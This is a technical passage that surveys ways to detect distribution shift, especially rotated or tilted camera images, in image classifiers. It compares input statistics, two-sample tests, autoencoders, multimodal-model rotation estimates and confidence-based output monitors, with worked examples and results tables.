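- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey values. If $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i)$, divided by its maximum of 8. Low contrast gives low entropy.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels that differ clearly from their neighbours. The software applies a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with those around it, and counts the results of 25 or more.

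The software computes these properties for every training picture, fits a smooth curve to the values of each property and marks the extremes, where there was little or no training data. Dario and colleagues use the same four properties in their runway monitor and flag an image if any of them is extreme. If each pair of limits excludes 1% of normal pictures, the four checks together flag up to 4% of them. Torens and colleagues also describe a combined check, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's properties are from the average while allowing for properties that usually rise and fall together. It can flag a picture whose brightness and entropy are each normal but rarely occur together.

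These monitors are fast, and an engineer can see which property caused an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues judge them good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting subtler changes.

For geometric changes, the weakness is severe. Take a picture of four pixels with grey values 10 and 200 in the top row and 60 and 130 in the bottom row. A quarter-turn clockwise puts 60 and 10 in the top row and 130 and 200 in the bottom row. The average is 100 both times, because the same four numbers have only changed places. The same holds for a square picture of any size. If $x(u,v)$ is the grey value at position $(u,v)$ and $N$ is the number of pixels, the brightness is

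$$B = \frac{1}{255\,N}\sum_{u,v} x(u,v).$$

Rotating an image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees reorders the terms in this sum without changing them. Saturation is also an average over pixels, so it stays the same. Entropy depends only on how many pixels have each grey value, and the rotation doesn't change those counts.

Edge amount also stays the same when a picture is turned on its side, even though the filter compares neighbouring pixels. The usual Laplace filter gives equal weight to the neighbours above, below, left and right, so filtering the turned picture gives the same result as turning the filtered one, with the same number of edge pixels. Monitoring these four properties therefore doesn't detect a phone picture stored on its side. Collecting more pictures doesn't help, because if every picture keeps its four values, the distribution of those values over a thousand pictures doesn't change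 either.

A real 15-degree tilt changes the four values because some of the scene leaves the frame and other parts enter, but the change is probably small compared with the effect of a passing cloud on brightness. The monitor of Dario and colleagues caught many of the blurred, foggy, noisy and over-bright runway pictures in their test. The test included no rotated or translated pictures, so the result doesn't apply to a loose bracket.

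The blind spot comes from discarding positions, so keeping some of them would fix it. A monitor could subtract the average brightness of the bottom half of the frame from that of the top half. In daytime street scenes the difference is usually positive because the sky is at the top, and after a quarter-turn it should be close to zero. The monitor could also record the directions of the edges, in addition to their number. Lamp posts and walls produce many vertical edges, and a 15-degree tilt turns all of them by 15 degrees.

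### Comparing distributions

Developers can let software derive such measurements from the reference pictures instead of choosing them by hand. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reduces every picture to a short list of numbers, then uses a two-sample test to compare the lists from the reference set with those from deployment.

One way to reduce each picture to fewer numbers is *principal component analysis*. It finds the patterns of light and dark that account for most of the variation among the reference pictures, then scores each picture on how strongly it contains each pattern. Rabanser and colleagues keep 32 patterns, which account for about 80% of the variation in CIFAR-10. Each pattern is tied to positions in the frame, so a quarter-turn usually changes a picture's scores. Another way is an *autoencoder*, a neural network whose encoder compresses the picture to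 32 numbers and whose decoder approximates the picture from them. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original. The monitor keeps the 32 numbers.

To compare the two sets on one of the 32 dimensions, Rabanser and colleagues use the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. For any value $z$, let $F_p(z)$ be the share of reference pictures that score $z$ or less and $F_q(z)$ the same share among the new pictures. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

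$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_p(z) - F_q(z)\right|.$$

Chance produces some gap even when the images have not changed. The test therefore computes a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets come from the same distribution. An operator running a single test might raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, but using this rule for 32 tests would give far too many false alarms, since each test has a 5% chance of one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted overall error rate $\alpha$ by the number of tests $K$, which equals the number of dimensions. The monitor then raises an alarm only when some p-value is below $\alpha/K$, which here is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

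Suppose the traffic office tests a window of 50 new pictures against a much larger reference set. With $n$ new pictures, the probability that chance alone produces a gap larger than $d$ on one dimension is about $2e^{-2nd^2}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha/K$ and solving for $d$ gives the smallest gap that triggers the alarm:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 1280}{100}} \approx 0.27.$$

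If 40% of the reference pictures score below some value, we would expect about 20 of the 50 new ones to do the same. The monitor raises an alarm at that value only if about 34 do, which is a large change. A tilt that moves one bell-shaped score by half a standard deviation produces a true gap of only about 0.20, and the window would need about 90 pictures for a gap of that size to cross the threshold.

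Under the correction, the required gap grows slowly with $K$, because $K$ appears inside a logarithm. Testing all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit instead of 32 dimensions raises the required gap from 0.27 to 0.32. The number of pictures matters more, and with 500 a gap of 0.085 is enough.

All of this assumes that the pictures are independent, but consecutive frames from a fixed camera are not. If 50 frames carry only as much information as five independent ones, chance alone will usually produce a gap above 0.27 on any given dimension, and the monitor will raise false alarms constantly. Rabanser and colleagues leave such correlated streams to future work. The traffic office can reduce the problem by taking its 50 frames from different hours or days, though this delays the alarm. It also has to match the conditions of the reference set, because night frames differ from daytime frames even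 when the camera is straight.

Separate tests on each dimension can miss a change in how the dimensions relate to one another. Suppose that in the reference set, pictures that score high on one pattern also score high on another, while in the new set, high scores on one go with low scores on the other. If each pattern's scores taken alone are spread as before, all 32 tests will find nothing. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole pictures instead. It starts from a measure of similarity between two lists of numbers $x$ and $\tilde{x}$,

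$$\kappa(x,\tilde{x}) = e^{-\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert^2/\sigma},$$

which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set the scale $\sigma$ to the median distance between pictures in the two sets combined. With $m$ reference pictures $x_i$ and $n$ new pictures $x'_i$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j).$$

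The first term is the average similarity among reference pictures, the second is the average among new pictures, and the third is twice the average similarity between reference pictures and new ones. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero. If pictures within each set have an average similarity of 0.6 but pictures from different sets only 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2.

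To decide whether 0.2 is large, the software mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and checks how often a random split gives a value at least as high. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, so Rabanser and colleagues used this test on at most 1,000 new pictures. To their surprise, the separate tests with the Bonferroni correction performed about as well overall.

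These tests can reveal rotations that a person would overlook. Rabanser and colleagues used them to detect a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, which should differ only by chance. Many of the most unusual pictures showed the digit 6. On average, the training sixes were turned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and better centred. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the pixels gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the corrected threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Because the sixes also differ in shape and position, rotation alone may not explain the result. The difference did not appear to harm the classifier.

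Any reduction of images to a few numbers can hide a change, because many different pictures share the same 32 scores. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but speculate that such cases are very rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. That may be right for their 32 dimensions, but an ordinary phone fault can change images without changing their brightness, saturation, entropy or edge amount.

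A *domain classifier*, a network trained to tell new pictures from reference pictures, does not require choosing a reduction in advance. Lawrence and colleagues used the same trained-network test to look for preferred orientations. The classifier needs enough new pictures to train on, but it can show the staff which pictures it most confidently assigns to the new set. If these all lean to the left, the staff can see at once what is wrong.

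### Reconstruction and density models

A monitor can also use an autoencoder to check pictures one at a time. An autoencoder trained on pictures of upright streets should reconstruct a sideways one poorly. The monitor measures the difference between the picture and its reconstruction and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers have used this approach in a driving simulator to detect changes in the weather before the simulated car made driving errors.

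*Density models* estimate how probable a picture is under the reference distribution. The monitor flags pictures whose probability is too low, although the classifier may still classify them correctly.

Ferreira and colleagues expect reconstruction to detect more changes in content than simple statistics can, because the autoencoder learns its features from the training pictures. But two networks can learn different features from the same data. An autoencoder may rebuild a tilted bus almost perfectly, because its edges and textures are familiar, while the classifier mislabels the bus. The autoencoder may also do a poor job of rebuilding a picture that the classifier labels correctly.

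The argument for leaving the classifier out is weaker when the monitor is an autoencoder. Dario and colleagues want to avoid alarms that might result from a model misreading the picture, but an autoencoder is also a model and can misread an ordinary picture. The classifier cannot have caused the autoencoder's alarm, but the traffic office still has to decide whether the camera moved or the autoencoder failed on a normal frame. Only monitors that use plain measurements, such as average brightness or a tilt sensor's reading, avoid this problem entirely.

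The choice of reference set also matters. An autoencoder trained on the classifier's augmented images learns to reconstruct tilted streets, so it won't detect when a loose bracket tilts the camera.

### Black corners

The black wedges left by software rotation are large enough to mislead a test of these monitors. Take a square picture with sides of length 1 and rotate it by 45 degrees within a fixed frame of the same size. The distance from the centre of the frame to each corner is $\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 0.707. The nearest edge of the rotated picture crosses that diagonal at a right angle, 0.5 from the centre. Each corner of the frame therefore contains an empty triangle whose height is $h = 0.707 - 0.5 = 0.207$. The triangle is half of a small square cut along its diagonal, so its area is $h^2$, and the four triangles together have the area

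$$4h^2 = 4\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}-1}{2}\right)^2 = 3 - 2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.17.$$

When a square image is rotated 45 degrees about its center and kept in a frame of the same size, 17% of the frame is left empty, and the software has to fill it with something, usually black. For an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the empty share is $\sin 2\theta/(1+\sin\theta+\cos\theta)^2$, so even a 15-degree rotation leaves 10% of the frame empty.

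Black corners reduce an average brightness of 0.5 to about 0.45 when the picture is rotated by 15 degrees and 0.41 at 45 degrees. They also add a spike at zero to the grey-value counts. Summary statistics that miss a quarter-turn completely may therefore appear to detect a 45-degree rotation well. A rule that only checked whether the four corner pixels are black would separate rotated pictures from upright ones almost perfectly in the laboratory, but it would miss the tilted junction camera.

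In a fair test, upright and rotated pictures have the same borders. The researcher can black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both sets. This circle keeps about 79% of the picture, and rotation leaves no empty triangles inside it. Interpolation during rotation also lowers the edge amount. Resampling the upright pictures too, for example by shifting them half a pixel, removes most of this difference. Quarter-turns of a square picture need neither precaution.

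### Estimating the orientation directly

A monitor could estimate the angle of rotation directly instead of using statistics. Besides detecting the rotation, this would let an operator rotate the frames back. One way to get the angle is to prompt a general-purpose model that accepts images.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can do this. They collected photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, and removed those whose orientation people could not recognise, such as a plain tabletop seen from above. They rotated each remaining photograph counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked the model to choose among the four angles, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 50 photographs that both people and models judged.

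| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| GPT-4o with voting | 86 | 88 | 80 | 86 |

The models recognised upright pictures and usually upside-down ones, but did badly on quarter-turns. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether a picture had turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" about 85% of the time, whichever way the picture had turned. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%. On quarter-turns, whenever its accuracy rose for one direction, it fell for the other.

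The results are less damaging for monitoring than they look, because a monitor only needs to detect that a picture is not upright, and GPT-4o's most common error was to mistake one quarter-turn for the other. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro also labelled every upright picture correctly, so none of them would have raised a false alarm. But 50 photographs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a model that wrongly flags 5% of upright pictures still has about an 8% chance of getting all 50 right.

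Voting also makes the estimated direction of rotation more reliable. The software makes four versions of the incoming picture, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and has the model estimate the rotation of each. It then subtracts the added turn from each estimate and takes the majority answer. If the picture arrived at a quarter-turn, one version is upright and one is upside down, and GPT-4o identifies those two orientations most accurately. The method needs four model calls per picture and assumes that pictures are rotated only by quarter-turns.

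That assumption fits a phone picture stored on its side but not a tilted camera. The models did worse when Niu and colleagues offered them more angles to choose from or asked for the angle as a number, so there is little reason to expect them to detect a 15-degree tilt. A longer window may not help much at the junction either, because the model is likely to make the same mistake on nearly identical frames. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

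*RotBench* is also not evidence against using a network trained only to estimate rotation. Niu and colleagues note that other researchers trained convolutional networks to do this as early as 2015. Such a network needs no human labelling, because the developers can rotate their own upright pictures by known angles. They must keep the black corners this creates out of the training pictures, or the network may learn to estimate the angle from the corners instead of the scene. For a fixed camera, software can also match objects such as kerbs and lamp posts between an old frame and a new one, then calculate the angle and offset from their positions.

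A motion sensor can measure the camera angle without using the image. The drone of Torens and colleagues carries a downward-facing camera that tilts whenever the drone speeds up or slows down. A monitor reads the aircraft's attitude from the flight controller and checks that the camera angle stays within 10 degrees either way, a limit based on the training images and engineering judgment. The aircraft may operate with camera angles up to 45 degrees, so the monitor can reject the detector's results while the flight remains within its limits. Dario and colleagues classify such checks separately, as operational design domain monitoring, and point out that fixed rules like these can be verified and certified.

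Few methods detect the loose bracket better than a tilt sensor, which can identify a 15-degree roll from a single reading, in the dark or in fog, without reference pictures. But it has to be attached to the camera housing, since a sensor on the pole stays level while the bracket slips. Because it measures the direction of gravity, it cannot detect the camera swinging to the left about a vertical axis. It also cannot detect a new cropping step that shifts the content by 20 pixels, because the camera has not moved.

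## The case for monitoring the classifier's outputs

Supporters of output monitors would watch the classifier's labels and probabilities directly, because the traffic office acts on the labels and never on the pixels. They argue that nobody needs an alarm if a small tilt leaves every bus labelled "bus" with the same probability as before. A new cropping step, by contrast, may well change the labels and probabilities while leaving a tilt sensor's reading unchanged.

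Output monitors also require little computation. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, while a classifier with three labels returns only three probabilities, which it has to compute anyway. Many suppliers who keep their network secret still provide its confidence in each prediction.

Sun and Lampert (2019) treat these advantages as requirements in *KS(conf)*. They say a monitor should work with any trained classifier without access to its internal layers, work without knowing in advance how the pictures might change, and let the operator set the false-alarm rate. They stress the false-alarm rate because operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

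### Confidence in a single picture

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a score $s_k$. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a frame scores 2 for "bus", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "empty road". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probability of "bus" is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. If a tilt changes the scores to 1.2, 1 and 0.6, that probability falls to 0.42.

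The simplest output monitor flags a picture if the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the confidence in the predicted label, falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the tilted frame here. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper showed that a monitor doesn't need a density model of the pictures, and five years later the score was still a baseline that was hard for newer methods to beat.

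However, ordinary pictures, such as an upright frame of a distant bus in the rain, can also get low confidence. To measure the overlap, Sun and Lampert turned 100,000 ImageNet photographs by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and ran them through five convolutional networks. The AUROC of the confidence was between 0.62 and 0.74.

They also estimated the *total variation distance* between the confidences of normal and turned pictures. This is the largest difference, over all sets of confidence values, between the share of turned pictures whose confidence falls in the set and the share of normal ones. It limits every monitor that uses only the confidence on a single picture, because such a monitor flags the pictures whose confidence falls in some set. The share of turned pictures in that set is the monitor's true-positive rate, and the share of normal pictures is its false-positive rate, so the two rates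 can differ by at most the total variation distance. For a ResNet-50 and a turn of 90 degrees, the distance was 0.30. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of normal pictures can therefore catch at most 31% of the turned ones with such a monitor.

### Comparing the confidences in a window

Sun and Lampert's own method, KS(conf), compares the classifier's confidences on a window of pictures with those on a reference set. It runs the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on one number per picture, the confidence, whereas the input monitor ran the test on 32.

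The operator first calibrates the monitor while someone is there to confirm that the camera is set up properly. The software runs the classifier on $n$ normal pictures and sorts the confidences. It then builds a function $F$ that assigns the $k$-th smallest confidence the value $k/(n+1)$ and joins these points with straight lines. With four reference confidences of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98, the values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a new confidence of 0.70 gets 0.3. As long as nothing changes, the values $F$ assigns to new pictures' confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1.

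In use, the software converts the confidences of $m$ new pictures, sorts the results as $Z'_1, \dots, Z'_m$ and finds their largest deviation from an even spread:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_{k}\ \max\left(Z'_k - \frac{k-1}{m},\ \frac{k}{m} - Z'_k\right).$$

It raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. The formula for the input monitor's threshold still holds approximately, with one test instead of 32.

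Suppose three new frames have confidences of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, which convert to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All three converted values lie at or below 0.3, where an even spread would put only 30% of them, so the deviation is 0.7. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the exact threshold for three frames is 0.71, so the monitor raises no alarm. For ten frames the threshold is 0.41, so the same deviation would trigger one.

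With 50 pictures, the output monitor's threshold is about 0.19, compared with 0.27 for the input monitor, because a single test needs no Bonferroni correction. The output monitor can therefore detect a gap of a given size with about half as many pictures. This advantage disappears if the tilt changes the classifier's confidence less than it changes the input monitor's measurements.

For each change, Sun and Lampert looked for the smallest window at which KS(conf), with a false-alarm rate of 1%, raised an alarm in all of 10,000 trials. These are the results for a turn of 90 degrees:

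| Network | Error on normal pictures | AUROC, single pictures | Total variation distance | Pictures per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet25 | 48.4% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 300 |
| SqueezeNet | 45.6% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 300 |
| VGG19 | 28.7% | 0.74 | 0.35 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.1% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 100 |
| NASNet-A-large | 17.5% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 300 |

Detecting turns of 180 and 270 degrees also took 100 or 300 pictures. So the same signal that misses most sideways pictures when they are checked one at a time can reliably detect the change within a few hundred. NASNet, the most accurate network, gave the weakest signal. That doesn't show that rotation reduced its accuracy less, since Sun and Lampert point out that steadier confidence does not imply more accurate labels.

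The experiment included no small tilts or translations, and the test assumes independent pictures, as the input monitor's does.

### Testing the predicted labels

A monitor can also use the classifier's predicted labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) developed this approach for *label shift*, in which the frequency of each class, $p(y)$, changes but the distribution of images within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. In the paper's motivating example, medical diagnosis, an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

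Under this assumption, the classifier's error rates within each class also stay the same. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $q$ describes the new data, then

$$q(\hat{y}=i) = \sum_j p(\hat{y}=i \mid y=j)\, q(y=j).$$

Suppose the junction classifier labels 90% of the frames with a bus and 20% of the frames without one as "bus". If 30% of frames contain a bus, it will predict "bus" for 0.9 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 41% of them. If a strike reduces the true share to 10%, the classifier will predict "bus" for 27% of frames. The staff can recover the true share from the predictions alone, as (0.27 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 10%.

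Monitoring a classifier's outputs can reveal a change in class frequencies even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. Its confusion matrix, the table of its error rates, only has to be invertible, meaning that different class frequencies always lead to different prediction frequencies. A two-sample test on the predictions can then detect a change in the true class frequencies.

Two-sample tests on a trained classifier's outputs are called *black-box shift detection*. One version compares the counts of predicted labels. Another compares the full probability vectors, using a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each class and a Bonferroni correction. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated these tests on many kinds of shift and found that they performed best overall.

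The number of classes matters in both versions. Sun and Lampert tried a test of label counts on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and got far too many false alarms. As a rule of thumb, this test needs at least five expected pictures per class, which means 5,000 pictures for ImageNet if the classes are equally common. For a junction classifier whose rarest label makes up 5% of predictions, 100 pictures are enough. With the full probability vector and a window of 50 pictures, the gap that triggers an alarm rises from 0.22 with three classes to 0.33 with 1,000.

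A geometric change breaks the assumption behind Lipton and colleagues' method. When the camera tilts, buses are as common as before but look different in the pictures, so $p(x \mid y)$ changes while $p(y)$ stays the same. Suppose the classifier now recognises only 60% of the buses and still reports a bus in 20% of the other frames. It predicts "bus" for 0.6 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 32% of frames. The monitor may well raise an alarm, but the correction formula would wrongly put the share of buses at 17%. If the tilt also raises the false positive rate from 20% to 33%, the classifier predicts "bus" for about 41% of frames, as it did before the tilt, and a test of label counts would not detect the change.

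### Why equal outputs do not imply equal images

If the reference pictures and the new pictures have the same distribution, the classifier's outputs on them do too. To prove this, let $f$ be the classifier, $p$ the distribution of the reference pictures, and $q$ the distribution of the new ones. Let $A$ be any set of outputs, such as all those with the label "bus" and a confidence above 0.9, and let $f^{-1}(A)$ be the set of all pictures that give an output in $A$. The probability of an output in $A$ is then $p(f^{-1}(A))$ for the reference pictures and $q(f^{-1}(A))$ for the new ones. If $p$ and $q$ are the same, these two probabilities are equal for every set $A$, so the two output distributions are the same.

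If the distribution of the classifier's outputs changes, the distribution of the images must have changed too. An output monitor can still raise a false alarm when the images in a window happen to be unusual. This inference assumes that the classifier $f$ stays the same, so developers have to recalibrate the monitor after retraining it.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the conveyor-belt camera that someone remounted upside down reads only 6s and 9s, in a typeface where each digit is the other turned upside down. The digits are printed above a barcode, which the classifier ignores.

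| Camera | 50 parcels marked 6 | 50 parcels marked 9 | Labels in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | "6" with confidence 0.95 | "9" with confidence 0.95 | 50 "6", 50 "9" | 100% |
| Upside down | "9" with confidence 0.95 | "6" with confidence 0.95 | 50 "6", 50 "9" | 0% |

The label counts, the confidences and the full probability vectors have the same distribution in both rows, so no output monitor can detect the change, however many parcels it checks. An input monitor could, because the barcode has moved from the bottom of the picture to the top. The example depends on the two digits being equally common. If 60 of the 100 parcels carried a 6, the label counts would change from 60 and 40 to 40 and 60, and an output monitor with a large enough window could detect that, although the confidences would still not change.

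Sun and Lampert's test on mirrored photographs comes close to a real case. All writing in the photographs runs backwards, yet KS(conf) could not reliably detect the mirroring even with 10,000 pictures per window. Sun and Lampert suggest that the networks learned that the world has no preferred left or right, either from ordinary training images or from mirrored copies of them. Missing the change probably did no harm here, but on the conveyor belt an undetected change would send every parcel to the wrong place.

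### Confidence on rotated and translated digits

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studied how a classifier's confidence changes as images move further from the training data. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on upright MNIST digits, then tested it on digits rotated or cyclically translated by increasing amounts.

They compared seven ways of producing the probabilities:

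- The plain network uses its softmax probabilities directly.
- *Temperature scaling* divides the scores by a constant before the softmax step. The developers choose the constant on held-out normal pictures.
- *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results.
- An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, in this case ten.
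- *Stochastic variational inference* (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network, draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions.
- Two cheaper variants apply dropout or SVI only to the last layer.

Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all seven methods as rotation and translation increased. The methods differed in how confident the networks were when they made mistakes. Ovadia and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose the second of three classes is correct. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.57, while 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.22. Both predictions are wrong, but the second scores better because it put less probability on the wrong classes.

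SVI had the lowest accuracy on normal digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. Temperature scaling did worse under shift than every method except the plain network. Its constant had made the probabilities accurate for upright digits but not for rotated ones.

In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) analysed the same predictions in a form that is easier to interpret. For each picture, they took the smallest set of labels whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. *Coverage* is the share of these sets that contain the correct label, and *width* is the average number of labels in a set. The figures for shifted digits are averages over rotations from 15 to 180 degrees, or over all translations.

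| Method | Normal digits: coverage, width | Rotated digits: coverage, width | Translated digits: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.7%, 1.03 | 47%, 1.75 | 48%, 1.80 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.9%, 1.06 | 52%, 2.27 | 54%, 2.35 |
| Ensemble | 99.8%, 1.04 | 52%, 2.09 | 54%, 2.33 |
| SVI | 100.0%, 1.55 | 71%, 4.85 | 75%, 5.68 |

The plain network's sets should contain the correct digit at least 95% of the time, but on rotated digits they did so less than half the time. These probabilities are therefore not a reliable guide to which labels to trust. SVI had better coverage largely because its sets listed about half of the ten digits. But a monitor only has to detect a change, and a rise in average set width from 1.03 to 1.75 is a clear signal over a window of pictures. Kompa and colleagues suggest using width to detect distribution shift.

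However, the signal does not grow steadily with the angle. At 15 degrees, all seven methods still had coverage of at least 95%, and most showed no appreciable increase in width. Coverage then fell, but beyond about 120 degrees it rose again and the sets became narrower. Kompa and colleagues attribute this to digits such as 0 and 8, which look the same upside down. An operator therefore can't infer the angle from the signal, because if a camera turns past 120 degrees, the monitor's reading will move back towards normal as the camera moves further from upright.

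The results for digits don't transfer directly to photographs. On CIFAR-10, cyclic translations lowered the plain network's coverage only from 97% to 93%. One likely reason is that Ovadia and colleagues trained that network on randomly cropped pictures, so images with displaced content were closer to its training data.

### Confident mistakes

The main objection to output monitors is that a classifier can be highly confident and wrong. The paper that introduced the maximum softmax probability called it "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". The confidence can mislead because the softmax formula compares the class scores only with one another and doesn't measure how far a picture is from the training data. If an unfamiliar picture doubles the scores in the earlier example to 4, 2 and 0, the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87.

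Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, demonstrate this on points from two crescent-shaped classes. The network's confidence was low only near the boundary between the crescents and was high even far from all the training points. In one of their two ImageNet tests, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.28, which is worse than guessing, because the network was usually more confident on the out-of-distribution pictures than on normal ones. When Sun and Lampert replaced photographs with random black and white pixels, NASNet was more confident on these images than on real photographs and labelled every one "window screen".

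Rotation still causes large errors in newer classifiers. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025), a fine-tuned vision transformer's accuracy fell from 98.9% on an ordinary test set to 53.0% on a rotated one. Two papers from 2026 test indirectly whether confidence reflects such errors. Their software tries several orientations of each input and keeps the one with the highest confidence, which works only if confidence is highest near the correct pose.

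In *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026), this search greatly improved the recognition of strongly rotated digits but lowered accuracy on upright ones, because the confidence was sometimes higher at a wrong angle. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) applies a similar search to objects recorded as 3D points. With a single classification confidence per object, the search gained 0.015 on geometric distortions but lost 0.070 on noisy inputs. It was more reliable when the model labelled every point, which gave many confidences per object. Both papers suggest that higher confidence is weak evidence that an image is upright, but neither is conclusive for image classifiers, because the first uses decision trees and the second uses no photographs.

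One reply to the objection is to use an ensemble, since separately trained networks often disagree on unfamiliar pictures, and averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, noise and other distortions. They measured the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The median error was 0.127 for the plain network, 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.037 with an ensemble. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but they need five times the computation and memory of one. The gain also varies between tests. On rotated digits, the ensemble's coverage was only five points better than the plain network's. In the ImageNet test where the softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.28, Kotelevskii and colleagues' ensemble reached 0.52, about the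 same as guessing.

Another reply is to recalibrate for the new conditions. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, take labelled normal pictures, distort copies of them at several strengths and find the best temperature for each strength. The software then computes the average confidence on new pictures, of which about 100 are enough, and uses the temperature from the distorted set whose average is closest. On sketches of ImageNet classes, this reduced the calibration error from 22% to 11%, compared with 16% for ordinary temperature scaling. On another collection, which mixes artwork, clip art and photographs, it did slightly worse than no recalibration.

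Salvador and colleagues did not test rotations. The traffic office could try the method with rotated copies of its own labelled frames. But if average confidence falls and then rises again with the angle, as the digits suggest it might, two very different angles can have the same average, and the software may choose the wrong temperature. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) tracks calibration itself over time, but checking whether confidence matches accuracy requires correct labels, which the office doesn't have for new frames.

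Window-level tests avoid much of the problem because they do not require accurate confidences. KS(conf) depends only on how the new confidences rank among the reference ones, so consistent overconfidence does not affect it. It also detects rises in confidence. When Sun and Lampert showed their networks only bobcats, an animal absent from the training classes, the confidences were higher overall than on normal pictures. A test for a fall in average confidence missed every window of 1,000 pictures, while KS(conf) detected them all.

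KS(conf) detects changes in the distribution of a classifier's confidences, and more severe image degradation does not always produce a larger change. When 60% of the pixels were defective, KS(conf) detected the fault in NASNet's outputs with 30 images. At 80%, it needed 1,000 because NASNet's confidences had moved back towards their usual distribution.

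## The case for monitoring the classifier's internal states

No output monitor could detect the upside-down conveyor-belt camera, because the classifier ignored the barcode and swapped the two digits symmetrically. But the barcode was still in the pixels, and the classifier's first layers probably responded to its stripes before later layers discarded them. Supporters of internal-state monitors want to read the activations in those early layers, before that information is lost.

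Part of their case is mathematical. The output is computed from earlier layers' activations, so the earlier proof about images and outputs also applies to activations and outputs. If the output distribution changes, the activation distribution must have changed too, but the activation distribution can change without changing the output distribution. With enough images, a monitor that uses all of a layer's activations can therefore in principle detect every shift that an output monitor can, and some that the output monitor can't.

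The classifier's activations are also more relevant than the features of a separate autoencoder, because the classifier computes its label from them. They therefore show how this network processed the image.

### Distance from the class averages

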